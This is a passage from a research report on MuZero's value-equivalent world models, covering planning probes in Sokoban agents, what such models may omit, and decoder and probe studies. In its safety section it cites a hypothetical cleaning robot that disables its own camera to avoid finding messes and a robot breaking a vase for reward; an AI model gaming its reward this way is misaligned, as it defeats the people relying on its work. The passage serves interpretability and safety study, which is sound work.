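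He and colleagues come close to this position when they conjecture that the model helps mainly by improving the networks. They compare its role to that of the planning-like structures in some model-free agents. Schrittwieser and colleagues also provide some support. MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go with a smaller network, and they suggest that it may use each application of the dynamics function "to gain a deeper understanding of the position". They also describe the model in the Predictron, MuZero's ancestor, as a hidden layer of a deep neural network.

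The size of the network makes this reading plausible. In board games, the representation and dynamics functions each have 16 blocks of layers, so the hidden state for the current position has passed through 16 blocks and the one five imagined moves later has passed through 96. AlphaZero's network processes every position with the same 20 blocks, no matter how deep the position is in the search tree.

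But the lack of new information during the search does not settle whether it tests hypotheses. Craik's engineer learns nothing about steel while calculating whether the bridge will hold. The calculation is useful because it works out what the engineer's existing knowledge implies. AlphaZero uses its own value network to judge the positions at the end of each branch, yet few people would deny that it examines possible futures, since its simulator supplies the positions that the moves would really produce.

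The negative answer is therefore strongest when it focuses on the intermediate steps. The engineer's intermediate results correspond to forces in the bridge, and AlphaZero's correspond to positions on the board. MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to anything, provided that the rewards, policies and values predicted from them are right. "Deeper value function" is the better description if the hidden states correspond to nothing, but if they do correspond to something, the model may be both a deeper value function and an inner world.

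### By degree: a world as rich as its uses

A third answer is that inner worlds can be more or less detailed, and that a value-equivalent model is as detailed as the policies and goals it serves require. Dennett's gradualism favours this answer, since he calls his kinds of creature deliberate caricatures and expects intermediate cases between them. The claim about value-equivalent models is this report's own inference, but it follows naturally from the theory.

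Suppose that in one situation a ghost waits in the left-hand corridor, and in another the corridor is safe but has no pellets. Everything else is the same, and the values are as follows:

| What is on the left | Go left now | Circle round first, then go left |
|---|---|---|
| A ghost | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| An empty corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that only has to evaluate going left immediately can use the same hidden state for both situations. If it also has to evaluate circling round first, it must distinguish them, because the ghost may move away but the pellets will not come back. Craik's warning about symbols with two meanings applies only once the agent considers circling round. Even then, the model may represent the difference as "worth trying later" or "not worth trying later", without representing a ghost.

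Grimm and colleagues make this idea precise by showing that requiring a model to be value-equivalent for more policies and functions can only rule models out. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case, in which an agent competent at enough goals must contain the environment's transition probabilities. MuZero is somewhere in between, because it has to evaluate many action sequences but for only one kind of reward.

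This answer risks counting every value function as a very small inner world. Shea's distinction suggests a lower limit. If an agent only estimates how good its present situation is, it has a scale. It can begin to have a structure when it links imagined situations through its actions and uses those links to choose what to do. MuZero's design makes this possible, but a trained MuZero agent's links could still correspond poorly to the actual world.

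### Agents that plan without an explicit model

The negative answer depends on the assumption that a network trained to produce good values and actions does not amount to an inner world. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban tests this assumption. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent with no explicit model and no search procedure. Its network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the game board and processes it several times before each move. The team judged planning by the agent's behaviour, testing whether it handled new situations, learned from limited data, and made good use of extra computing time. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly.

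After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in learned simulator solved 84%, and the value iteration network, whose structure mirrors a planning calculation, solved 56%. When the levels had seven boxes instead of the usual four, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Forcing it to wait for up to ten steps before its first move gave it more time to compute and raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

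These results do not prove that DRC plans. A large image-processing network without the repeated computation solved 96% of the levels, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning. The benefit from waiting is stronger evidence because the network receives no new information during the pause. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a 2024 replication, found that this benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps, then grows for hard levels and shrinks for medium ones.

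Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside such an agent. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. The definition does not require an explicit world model.

They trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from the network's memory, to predict from which direction the agent will next step onto each square of the board, if at all, and in which direction it will next push a box off that square. The probes used only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer, but they did far better than probes given the visible board. Together, the predictions from the network's memory formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

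The routes changed as the network computed. In some examples, it first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. It seemed to extend several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the plans read by the probes predicted its later actions better. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes which parts of a Sokoban network's memory hold the plan and which filters extend it.

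### Changing the plan from outside

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. To change its plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit to a square's memory is simply

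new memory = old memory + probe vector

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team used random vectors of a similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type:

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
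| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely from set to set, but the probe vectors worked better in every case. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when these plans appeared in its memory.

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples. The Sokoban setup is also unusually favourable because the rules are fixed, the board is fully visible and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

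The Sokoban results weaken the negative answer in one respect, by showing that a network trained only on rewards can develop states that correspond to future events and guide its choices. So even if MuZero's model works like the internal structure of a model-free network, as He and colleagues speculate, the agent may still be planning.

The same results also weaken the argument that a separate dynamics function and a tree search give an agent an inner world, because an agent can plan without either. On the evidence so far, the Sokoban network's plans match the layout of the board, and editing them changes its behaviour. It is doubtful whether the same is true of MuZero. But MuZero takes a hypothetical action as input at every node of its search, while the Sokoban network has no such input, so researchers cannot directly query what it predicts would happen if it went left.

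Researchers could test MuZero with similar edits. In the junction example, they would need a probe that reads the ghost's position from the imagined hidden states. They would then change the state after "left" so that the probe reported no ghost, and let the search continue. If the model represents the ghost and uses that information, the value of going left should rise, circling round first should lose its advantage, and plans unrelated to the ghost should keep their values. If the edit changed nothing, or raised the value of every plan equally, that would suggest the model scores plans without representing the world in which they take place.

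## What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Suppose an engineer wants to know what a robot's plan will do before the robot carries it out. If the robot plans with a value-equivalent model, the definition guarantees only correct values for the chosen policies. The model may omit or misrepresent features of the world that do not affect reward, how much outcomes vary around their average, the path from one state to another, and why a state has a high or low value.

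For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 points for handing over a parcel and lose 1 point per step. It can go through the hall in four steps and knock over a vase, or take a back corridor in six steps without touching anything. The reward doesn't include the vase. Without discounting, the hall is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the corridor 10 − 6 = 4.

### Side effects that cost nothing

Two very different models give both routes their true values:

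| | Vase after a trip through the hall | Value of the hall | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Broken | 6 | 4 |
| Model with an unbreakable vase | Whole | 6 | 4 |
| Model without a vase | Not represented | 6 | 4 |

A planner would choose the hall with either model, as it would with a perfect one. Modeling the vase as unbreakable is the more dangerous error for the engineer, because if she decodes the predicted future, she will see a whole vase and may approve the plan. A missing vase might make her suspicious.

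Grimm and colleagues' theorem on superfluous features covers this case. They prove it by constructing a separate acceptable model for each value the superfluous feature can take, so the number of acceptable models grows with the amount of superfluous detail in the environment.

As with the lamp in the corridor, the theorem does not apply if some policy in the set reacts to the vase. A model that gave every possible policy its true value would therefore have to predict correctly whether the vase breaks. But the bound on MuZero's error covers only the policy that produced its games, and a robot that learns from this reward has no reason to react to the vase.

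Some side effects have a small influence on reward. If hitting the vase delayed the robot by one step, the model would have to predict the delay, but it would not have to distinguish the vase from a bump in the floor that caused the same delay. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, emphasizes effects that are hard to reverse and includes one environment inspired by the crate-pushing game Sokoban. If a robot only has to reach an exit, its model must predict whether a crate blocks the way, but not whether anyone could get the crate out of a corner afterwards.

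### The spread behind an average

The robot could also use a lift, which takes one step nine times out of ten and 31 steps when it gets stuck. The average is four steps, so the lift is worth 6, the same as the hall. A value-equivalent model may replace the varying time with its average and predict that the lift always takes four steps. The engineer would then not learn that one lift delivery in ten takes 31 steps.

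*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Farahmand and two colleagues, analyzes how this can harm a risk-averse agent. Such an agent might rank options by the average of their worst tenth of outcomes. By that measure the hall scores 6 and the lift scores −21, but in the model they tie at 6. The paper proves that proper value equivalence guarantees the best plan only for agents that rank options by their average return. It also shows that in some environments the possible loss grows with the agent's risk aversion.

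The proposed remedy is to make the model match the whole distribution of returns for each policy, which is enough for any attitude to risk. Describing a distribution can take infinitely many numbers, so a practical version matches only selected statistics, such as the mean and variance, and works only for attitudes to risk that depend on those statistics. Both versions would capture the lift's unreliability but not the breaking of the vase, because breaking it does not change the distribution of returns.

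### What MuZero's bins restore

In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero predicts value as a single number, so a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. In Atari, it spreads probability over a row of numerical bins, which Schrittwieser and colleagues say made training more stable when scores varied in size. Grimm and colleagues consider the bins inessential to MuZero's main ideas. That is reasonable because the planner uses only averages, but someone inspecting the model may be able to learn about risk from the bins.

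Each training target is still one number, which the program divides between the two nearest bins. If the bins are whole numbers, a target of 3.7 becomes 30% on bin 3 and 70% on bin 4. Murphy calls this encoding lossless because the weighted average of the two bins is again 3.7. Over many games, the best prediction is the average of these encodings. If a gamble in the next few steps earns 0 or 10 points with equal chance, and no points follow, half the targets are 0 and half are 10. A well-trained network then puts half the probability on each, whereas a single average would be 5.

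Now suppose the same gamble is twenty steps away. MuZero's target uses the search's value for everything after the first ten rewards, and that value is already an average. Ignoring discounting and errors in the search, every target is 5, and the network puts all its probability on 5. The bins therefore capture only the spread of rewards from the next ten steps. Since the agent chose an action every fourth frame and the games run at 60 frames a second, ten steps last about two-thirds of a second. A rollout can capture the spread of later rewards, because its later hidden states are closer to the gamble and have their own bins.

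Other methods, such as C51, learn the full distribution of returns. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts C51 with the two-bin encoding. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that MuZero's designers used their encoding without analysing it, and equates that encoding with a one-step form of distributional learning.

A small spread across the bins is also ambiguous, because a certain value of 3.7 is represented the same way as a gamble between 3 and 4 that averages 3.7. MuZero's search uses a single value for each node, so even when the bins show a risk, that risk doesn't affect which action is chosen.

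### The path and the reason

A model can also be wrong about the route. Grimm and colleagues' four-rooms model contained diagonal moves that no agent in the building could make. A model of the delivery robot could place it in the kitchen after two steps when it is in the hall, as long as the two places have the same value. If hygiene rules ban the robot from the kitchen but the reward does not include them, the engineer cannot check the plan by reading the robot's position from the imagined states, because they might show a violation that will not happen or leave out one that will.

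A value also doesn't show why a route is worth that amount. The corridor is worth 4 because it is slow. A four-step route on which the robot drops the parcel one time in five would also be worth 4, since 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. The engineer might fix the slowness by moving the loading bay and the drops by repairing the gripper.

MuZero's reward predictions help here because the model would predict six small losses on the slow route and only four on the other. The predictions would not show whether the robot drops the parcel because of a weak gripper or a bump in the floor. The model needs to distinguish these causes only if it must evaluate a policy that helps with one but not the other, such as slowing down.

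### When the reward leaves something out

These omissions matter most when the reward is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the source of the vase example, points out that a reward for one aspect of the environment may implicitly give the others no value. An agent may then do great damage for a tiny gain, as when the delivery robot breaks the vase to save two steps. If the owner values the vase at 20 points, the trip through the hall is actually worth 6 − 20 = −14.

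Because the reward does not depend on the vase, the robot has no reason to avoid it, and a value-equivalent model can leave the vase out. The model may therefore not show the damage that this mistake in the reward causes. An engineer who already suspected a problem with the vase could look for it, but she could also simply add the vase to the reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an agent whose reward covers only some of the attributes people care about, where all of these attributes compete for limited resources. It proves that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum.

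"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100. If the reward counts all four equally, the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If it counts only the first two and the minimum score is zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. A value-equivalent model of this system might have to track the combined amount the agent could still take from diversity and well-being, but not how much of each remained.

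The argument applies to variables that the reward omits, not to every mistake in a reward. Suppose the designer had included the vase in the reward, but with a penalty of only 1 point. The robot would still choose the hall, now worth 5 points, over the corridor, worth 4. But the model would have to predict the lost point, and the engineer could notice an extra penalty in the middle of the plan.

With other mistakes, a value-equivalent model can leave out only part of the evidence. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes. If the robot's reward depended only on the messes it saw, its model would have to predict that the camera goes dark, but not whether the floor is still dirty.

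As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising changes to the environment, measured by comparing the future under the agent's plan with the future if the agent had stayed passive. A model that predicts only reward and value cannot supply the two states to compare. The designer could instead calculate the penalty outside the model and subtract it from the reward. The model would then learn to predict the size of the penalty, but not necessarily what had changed.

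### What training may keep anyway

The definitions allow a model to omit details, but a trained network may still keep many of them. MuZero encodes whole frames, and no term in its loss specifically removes details that are not needed to predict the reward. If the robot's camera shows a vase, the hidden state for the current frame could easily contain some trace of it.

Imagined hidden states are less likely than the present one to be right about the vase. Training does not penalise the dynamics function for wrongly predicting what happens to the vase, so information about it might fade, or might stay the same after the robot has knocked it over. An engineer who finds information about the vase in the present hidden state therefore cannot assume that the model predicts what will happen to it. Researchers can use decoders and probes to study how much a particular model keeps.

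### Replaying the plan and reading the tree

Defenders of value-equivalent models can reply that the engineer does not need to read the imagined states, however strange they are, because "forward" in the search is the same command that drives the wheels. She can run the planned actions in a separate simulator that contains the vase and watch it break. This would reveal the side effect and the true path, and repeated runs with chance events would show the spread of outcomes.

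The reply is good where a simulator exists, but DeepMind developed MuZero for problems that lack one. The simulator must also include whatever might go wrong. The engineer has to run the whole agent in it rather than replay a fixed list of actions, because the agent searches again after every step and may choose differently when it sees something new. If she also wants to replay rejected plans, she may find that they include moves the simulator does not allow, since MuZero checks legality only for the current position.

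The engineer could also check the statistics stored in the search tree and see that the robot considered the corridor but rejected it over a difference of 2 points. That might lead her to ask whether anything in the hall is worth more than two steps. But the tree compares options only in points and does not list what the robot would damage. A low value is also weak evidence that an option is bad if the search visited it only once or twice.

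Another reply is that good pictures need not show what the planner uses. In the earlier example of a car waiting behind a bus, a decoder might draw a cyclist in the next lane even though the value network does not use that part of the hidden state. The picture would then give the wrong reason for the car's decision. Kim adds that a model trained only to predict recorded transitions can learn correlations without learning what would happen under different actions, so its pictures may be wrong for unfamiliar plans.

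This objection is strong if the engineer wants to know the planner's reasons, but weaker if she wants to know about side effects, because an accurate picture of a broken vase is useful even if the planner ignored the vase.

### World models designed for auditing

Some safety researchers want world models designed so that people can inspect them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model with a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model must cover every potential effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and people should be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs.

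Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects.

They do not discuss MuZero or other value-only models, but their definition implies that such a model could support a specification about reward but could not be relied on for a rule about vases.

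Their approach still resembles value equivalence in letting the model ignore whatever its purpose does not require. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends partly on the specification. But the specification is separate from the reward, so a designer who forgets the vase in the reward may remember it in the specification. Otherwise the specification needs a rule general enough to cover the vase, such as "do no harm", and they acknowledge that such rules are difficult to formalise.

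Their framework also supports the reply about replaying plans, because the AI system itself can remain uninterpretable if the world model and verifier can check its output. They suggest an interpretable world model may be easier to build than an interpretable policy that performs well, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that is good at chess. A robot could therefore plan with a value-equivalent model while a separate, auditable model checked its plans.

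They also recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup system if any appear. The robot could not use its own model for this. When the vase broke, the robot would lose 1 point per step, exactly as predicted, so it would detect no error.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories of cause and effect in natural language or formal logic. A second component would use these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

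One intended use is a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. For example, if two equally probable theories gave a 20% and a 0% chance of harm, the estimate would be 10%. Value-only models do not appear in the proposal's sections on model-based AI and interpretability.

Scientist AI would also leave things out, because it favours short theories. But it would learn from observations rather than rewards, so its theories would need to account for broken pieces on the floor. The engineer could ask it whether a plan would damage anything, even if she hadn't thought of the vase.

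A user might not always be able to follow the reasoning behind the answer. Bengio and colleagues expect some of the second component's predictions to be hard to interpret fully, although users could ask for more detailed explanations. They also acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods for generating theories only in specific domains, and only with theories short enough for fairly small networks to produce.

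## What decoders and probes recover from the hidden states

The engineer can use the theory to work out what information the robot's model can omit, but she has to examine a trained model's hidden states to find out what it has kept. Researchers have used decoders and probes to do this for MuZero and several other agents.

### How a probe and a decoder work

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

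estimate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

A researcher collects thousands of hidden states for which she knows the true answer, such as the position of a ball. She fits the weights on most of them and tests the probe on the rest. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 20 and the probe gives 5, R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that has learned nothing scores about 0. A negative score means that the probe does worse than guessing the average, usually because it has learned patterns in its training data that don't hold in the test data. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, can find information that a weighted sum misses.

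Researchers can train a decoder to produce a whole image from hidden states that are already fixed. If they instead train it together with the agent, its errors also change the hidden states, and the images then show what the agent learned with the decoder's help.

Decoded pictures can misrepresent what the hidden state contains. A decoder may omit a ball that the hidden state records, because the ball fills so few pixels. It may also draw a vase in the hall that the hidden state doesn't record, because every training image of the hall contained one.

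### Absent, unused or used

Suppose the delivery robot's hidden state contains the number of steps in the planned route, s₁, and perhaps a second number, s₂, which is 1 if the vase will be whole and 0 if it will be broken. Here are three possible models of the four-step route through the hall, each with a state that shows the vase as whole if it shows it at all:

| Hidden state | How the model computes value | Can a probe read the vase? | Value after changing s₂ to 0 |
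|---|---|---|---|
| (4) | 10 − s₁ | No | No such number to change |
| (4, 1) | 10 − s₁ | Yes | Stays at 6 |
| (4, 1) | 10 − s₁ − 20 × (1 − s₂) | Yes | Falls from 6 to −14 |

The first model contains no information about the vase, the second contains it but doesn't use it, and the third contains it and uses it. A probe gives the same result for the second and third models, so distinguishing them requires an intervention, meaning a change to the hidden state itself.

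In a real network, a property rarely has a number to itself. It usually corresponds to a direction, a particular mixture of many numbers. Elazar and colleagues proposed a way to remove such a direction in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models. They argue that a successful probe is no evidence for or against the model's use of the information. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the basic edit is

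new state = h − (h · w) w

With h = (4, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h · w is 4 and the new state is (1.6, −1.2). The probe's weighted sum is now 0, as it would be for any state after the same edit.

Almost any damage to a hidden state can harm performance, so a test that removes information from it needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full procedure. Researchers first show that the hidden state contains the information and that removing it makes the model perform worse. They then check that removing the same amount of random information does less harm, and that putting the original information back restores most of the performance.

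Researchers can also copy the relevant part of one hidden state into another and see whether the output changes to match. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing information tests whether it matters to the model's behaviour, while copying it tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour. Both kinds of edit are harder to interpret when properties are correlated. If the vase breaks whenever the robot takes the hall, a probe for the vase may be detecting the route instead, and an edit would change both.

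### Imagined paths that leave the encoded ones

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at hidden states that only MuZero's own training targets had shaped. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the whole situation. The hidden state in their main example had four numbers, which the team projected onto three dimensions so that they could plot it.

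At the start of training, all the encodings lay close together. By the end, they had spread out into a curved sheet that preserved much of the original grid of positions and velocities, stretched in some places and compressed in others. Low-value states lay on one side and high-value states on the other. Some neighbouring states on the grid ended up far apart because the car could not get from one to the other without a long detour.

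de Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero recovers essential parts of the environment's dynamics from a reward signal alone. This is good evidence that value-based training can preserve a state, but the task makes it easy. Both position and velocity affect how soon the car gets out, so an accurate value function needs both. MountainCar has nothing like the pictures on the corridor wall, which a model could safely forget. It also has a single goal, so situations that are a few moves apart tend to have similar values, and the plots cannot show whether the model arranged them by value or by how the car moves.

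The team then took the actions from a successful episode and drew two paths. One joined the encodings of the real observations. The other started from the same first encoding but used the dynamics function for every later step. The two paths should have matched, but the imagined one entered a completely different region. The team saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

MuZero's loss does not require imagined states to stay close to the encodings. The prediction function can learn to give the right values for both, so the drift need not harm planning. But if position corresponds to one direction in the encodings and to another in the imagined states, a probe trained on encodings will misread the agent's plans even when the imagined states contain the position. An engineer would have to train and test the probe on imagined states as well.

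de Vries and colleagues tried two additional losses to keep the paths together. One was a state-prediction loss that moved imagined states towards the encodings and not the other way round. The other trained a decoder to recover the true observation from each imagined state. In a pole-balancing task, where plain MuZero succeeded in about 75% of runs, neither loss helped. In MountainCar both sped up learning, especially the state-prediction loss, but all versions reached the same final performance. The team suggests that the losses help most when rewards are rare.

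They also "blindfolded" the trained MountainCar agents, letting them see a real observation only once every so many steps and making them act on imagined states in between. Every version still solved the task when it saw one observation in ten, although it had trained on rollouts of only three steps. One agent with the state-prediction loss managed with gaps of up to 200 steps, but the team ran this test only once. These tests show that imagined states contain enough information to choose good actions, and that the agent uses it, even when those states lie far from the encodings. They do not show which properties of the situation the states represent.

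### Boards and screens decoded from MuZero

Guei and colleagues decoded MuZero's hidden states in small-board Go, Gomoku, *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. Their decoder was part of the agent's training:

total loss = MuZero's loss + λ_d × reconstruction loss + λ_c × state-prediction loss

λ_d was 1 and λ_c was 0 for the board games, while λ_d was 25 and λ_c was 1 for the Atari games. The extra losses therefore shaped the hidden states, so the pictures do not show what a model trained purely on value would keep. Even the Atari agents without a decoder, the baseline for playing strength, had the state-prediction loss. The networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's, with two or three blocks of layers instead of 16.

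Images decoded from the hidden state for the current observation showed the stones accurately in board positions like those the final agent played. In the Atari games, most outlines were right, but the ball was missing in *Breakout* and the ghosts were blurred in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In situations from early training, which the final agent no longer reached, the images showed blurry stones where there were none, and bricks, ghosts and balls were sometimes missing.

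The decoded pictures became less accurate as the rollout grew longer. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects became inaccurate sooner. The team also plotted each decoded game as a path. In the board games, this path followed the real one fairly well even when the model had imagined everything since the first move. In the Atari games, it did so only when the model looked no more than five steps ahead, the length of the rollouts in training.

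Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between board games and Atari mainly to visual complexity. Another likely reason is that a move in Go almost determines the next board, whereas the next frame of *Ms. Pac-Man* also depends on how the ghosts move. The two groups are hard to compare directly because their loss weights differ, although this difference should have favoured the Atari pictures.

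The team varied the weights of the extra losses in Go and *Breakout* to see how much they mattered. The decoded Go boards were clear at every setting, apart from some misplaced stones when the decoder weight λ_d was below 1. In *Breakout*, the decoded images were mostly wrong with λ_d at 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the state-prediction loss made them much clearer. Scores did not follow the same trend. The best of the eight *Breakout* agents, with an average score of 384, had the lowest decoder weight.

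An agent can therefore play *Breakout* equally well whether or not its decoder produces a good image. One explanation is that the extra detail is present but the agent doesn't use it. Another is that all eight agents kept similar information, and a low weight left the decoder poorly trained. Training a new decoder on each agent's fixed hidden states would help decide between these explanations.

In Gomoku, the team decoded the nodes of a search tree. Legal positions were clear, but illegal ones, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, were blurred, as were positions after the end of the game. The values still stayed accurate for a while past the end. At one node, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the value still favours Black. The hidden state seems to carry forward the result of the game even when the decoder can no longer reconstruct the board. Blurred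 positions become more common near the end of a game and in larger searches, so an engineer who decodes a whole tree can expect many unreadable but harmless nodes.

The search can also tolerate inaccurate hidden states because it averages many values, as the earlier tests in Go showed. Guei and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument that treats each predicted value as the true value plus an error. A standard form of tree search still converges on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero as visits accumulate. They base that assumption on the same averages from recorded games, so it too fails when the errors do not cancel.

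### The same games with and without reconstruction

Anand and colleagues' study of new game levels provides a better test of purely value-trained states. They trained one MuZero agent with a reconstruction loss and another without it. The second agent also had a decoder, but the team blocked the decoder's errors from reaching the hidden states. They compared the agents' decoded frames in the games *Chaser* and *Climber* for the current moment and for five imagined steps ahead.

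With reconstruction, the model captured finer details, such as the positions of the characters and enemies. In *Chaser*, it predicted where the player's character would be several steps later. Without reconstruction, the hidden state had precise information about the character only at the current step.

Unlike the colour of a door, the character's position affects which rewards the agent can collect and whether an enemy will catch it, so an accurate model of value should need it. Anand and colleagues found the loss of this detail surprising, given the argument for value equivalence. They suggest that in varied environments it may be hard to learn even the dynamics that matter to the task from rewards alone. If so, a trained model will lack some information it needs, as well as the details that value equivalence allows it to drop.

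The evidence is a few frames from two games, which the team marked by eye as well captured, partly captured or missing. The decoders may also have been trained differently. The one for plain MuZero minimised the average pixel error, which can stay low even if a small character is missing, whereas the reconstruction agent's loss included the penalty for the worst pixel. A probe for the character's position would have avoided this problem.

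### Cards that nobody can see

In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) probed a plain MuZero agent that plays Skyjo, a card game in which part of the state is hidden from the players. Each player has a grid of 12 cards, many of them face down, and tries to finish with the lowest total. SkyNet is a version of MuZero that also learns to predict who will win and how the players will rank. Before making its predictions, it adds vectors to the hidden state that identify the player it is evaluating, the player whose turn it is and the number of players.

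Haile trained linear probes for seven features on hidden states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. The table gives R² for five of them:

| Feature | Plain MuZero | SkyNet, with the added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | 0.748 | 0.845 |
| Total of the visible cards | 0.477 | 0.539 |
| Total of the player's own face-down cards | Below 0 | 0.076 |
| Total of the opponent's face-down cards | Below 0 | 0.168 |
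| True lead in points | −1.062 | −0.334 |

Plain MuZero's hidden state contains much of what is visible on the table, although it was not trained to reproduce the cards. Most of this information helps to predict the result, which again fits the theory.

The negative scores for hidden cards do not establish Haile's conclusion that plain MuZero discards this information entirely. If the information were absent, a well-behaved probe would score about 0. A score of −1.062 shows that the probe failed to generalize from some games to others, which can easily happen when it has 512 weights to fit and the decisions within each game are alike. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so the number of face-down cards gives a reasonable estimate of their total. The probes could read that number from plain MuZero's hidden state, so unless the number refers to a different set of cards, the hidden state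 must also contain some information about the total.

Before the program added the vectors, SkyNet's hidden state scored below zero on both hidden totals. The vectors contain no information about the cards, so the improvement cannot come from that. They probably help by indicating whose cards the probe should report.

SkyNet won 75.3% of 1,000 games against plain MuZero at its best checkpoint. Haile also switched off the added vectors in a trained SkyNet agent, and the intact agent beat the altered one in 81.1% of games. This shows that the agent uses the vectors, but not that it uses the little information about hidden cards that the probes found, because Haile did not remove or change that information.

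### Models trained to predict frames or states

Models that predict observations should contain more of the scene. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of them on *Breakout* and *Pong*. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The best linear probes for *Breakout* had these R² scores:

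| Feature | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |

The column for raw pixels shows how well a probe does without any model. The paddle and the score are as easy to read from the screen as from the hidden states, so only the results for the ball show that the models have organised the information. In *Pong*, which has a simpler screen, both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

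Finding only the ball is an easier task for a probe than drawing the whole screen is for a decoder, so these results are hard to compare with the ball missing from Guei and colleagues' pictures of *Breakout*. Haile also used only linear probes, which can miss information that a nonlinear probe would find. In one of DIAMOND's layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

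Zhang also changed IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions and measured how much its predictions of the next symbols changed. Larger edits caused larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses the information. This is weaker evidence than the edits to the Sokoban network, where Bush and colleagues checked that the agent took the intended route and compared the results with random vectors. Pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports neither a comparison with random directions nor whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The ball edits also had only about a sixteenth of the effect of the paddle edits, and they test whether IRIS uses the ball to predict the next frame, not whether an agent uses it to choose actions.

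LeWorldModel isn't trained to reproduce images, but Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder that recovered the scene from its hidden state in Push-T, a block-pushing task. Linear probes estimated the block's location with a correlation of 0.99 to the true values, and its angle with a correlation of 0.90. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the decoded rollouts kept the overall scene and the cube's movement but lost details such as the gripper's angle. The probes also estimated the cube's orientation poorly. So a model that predicts states can lose details too.

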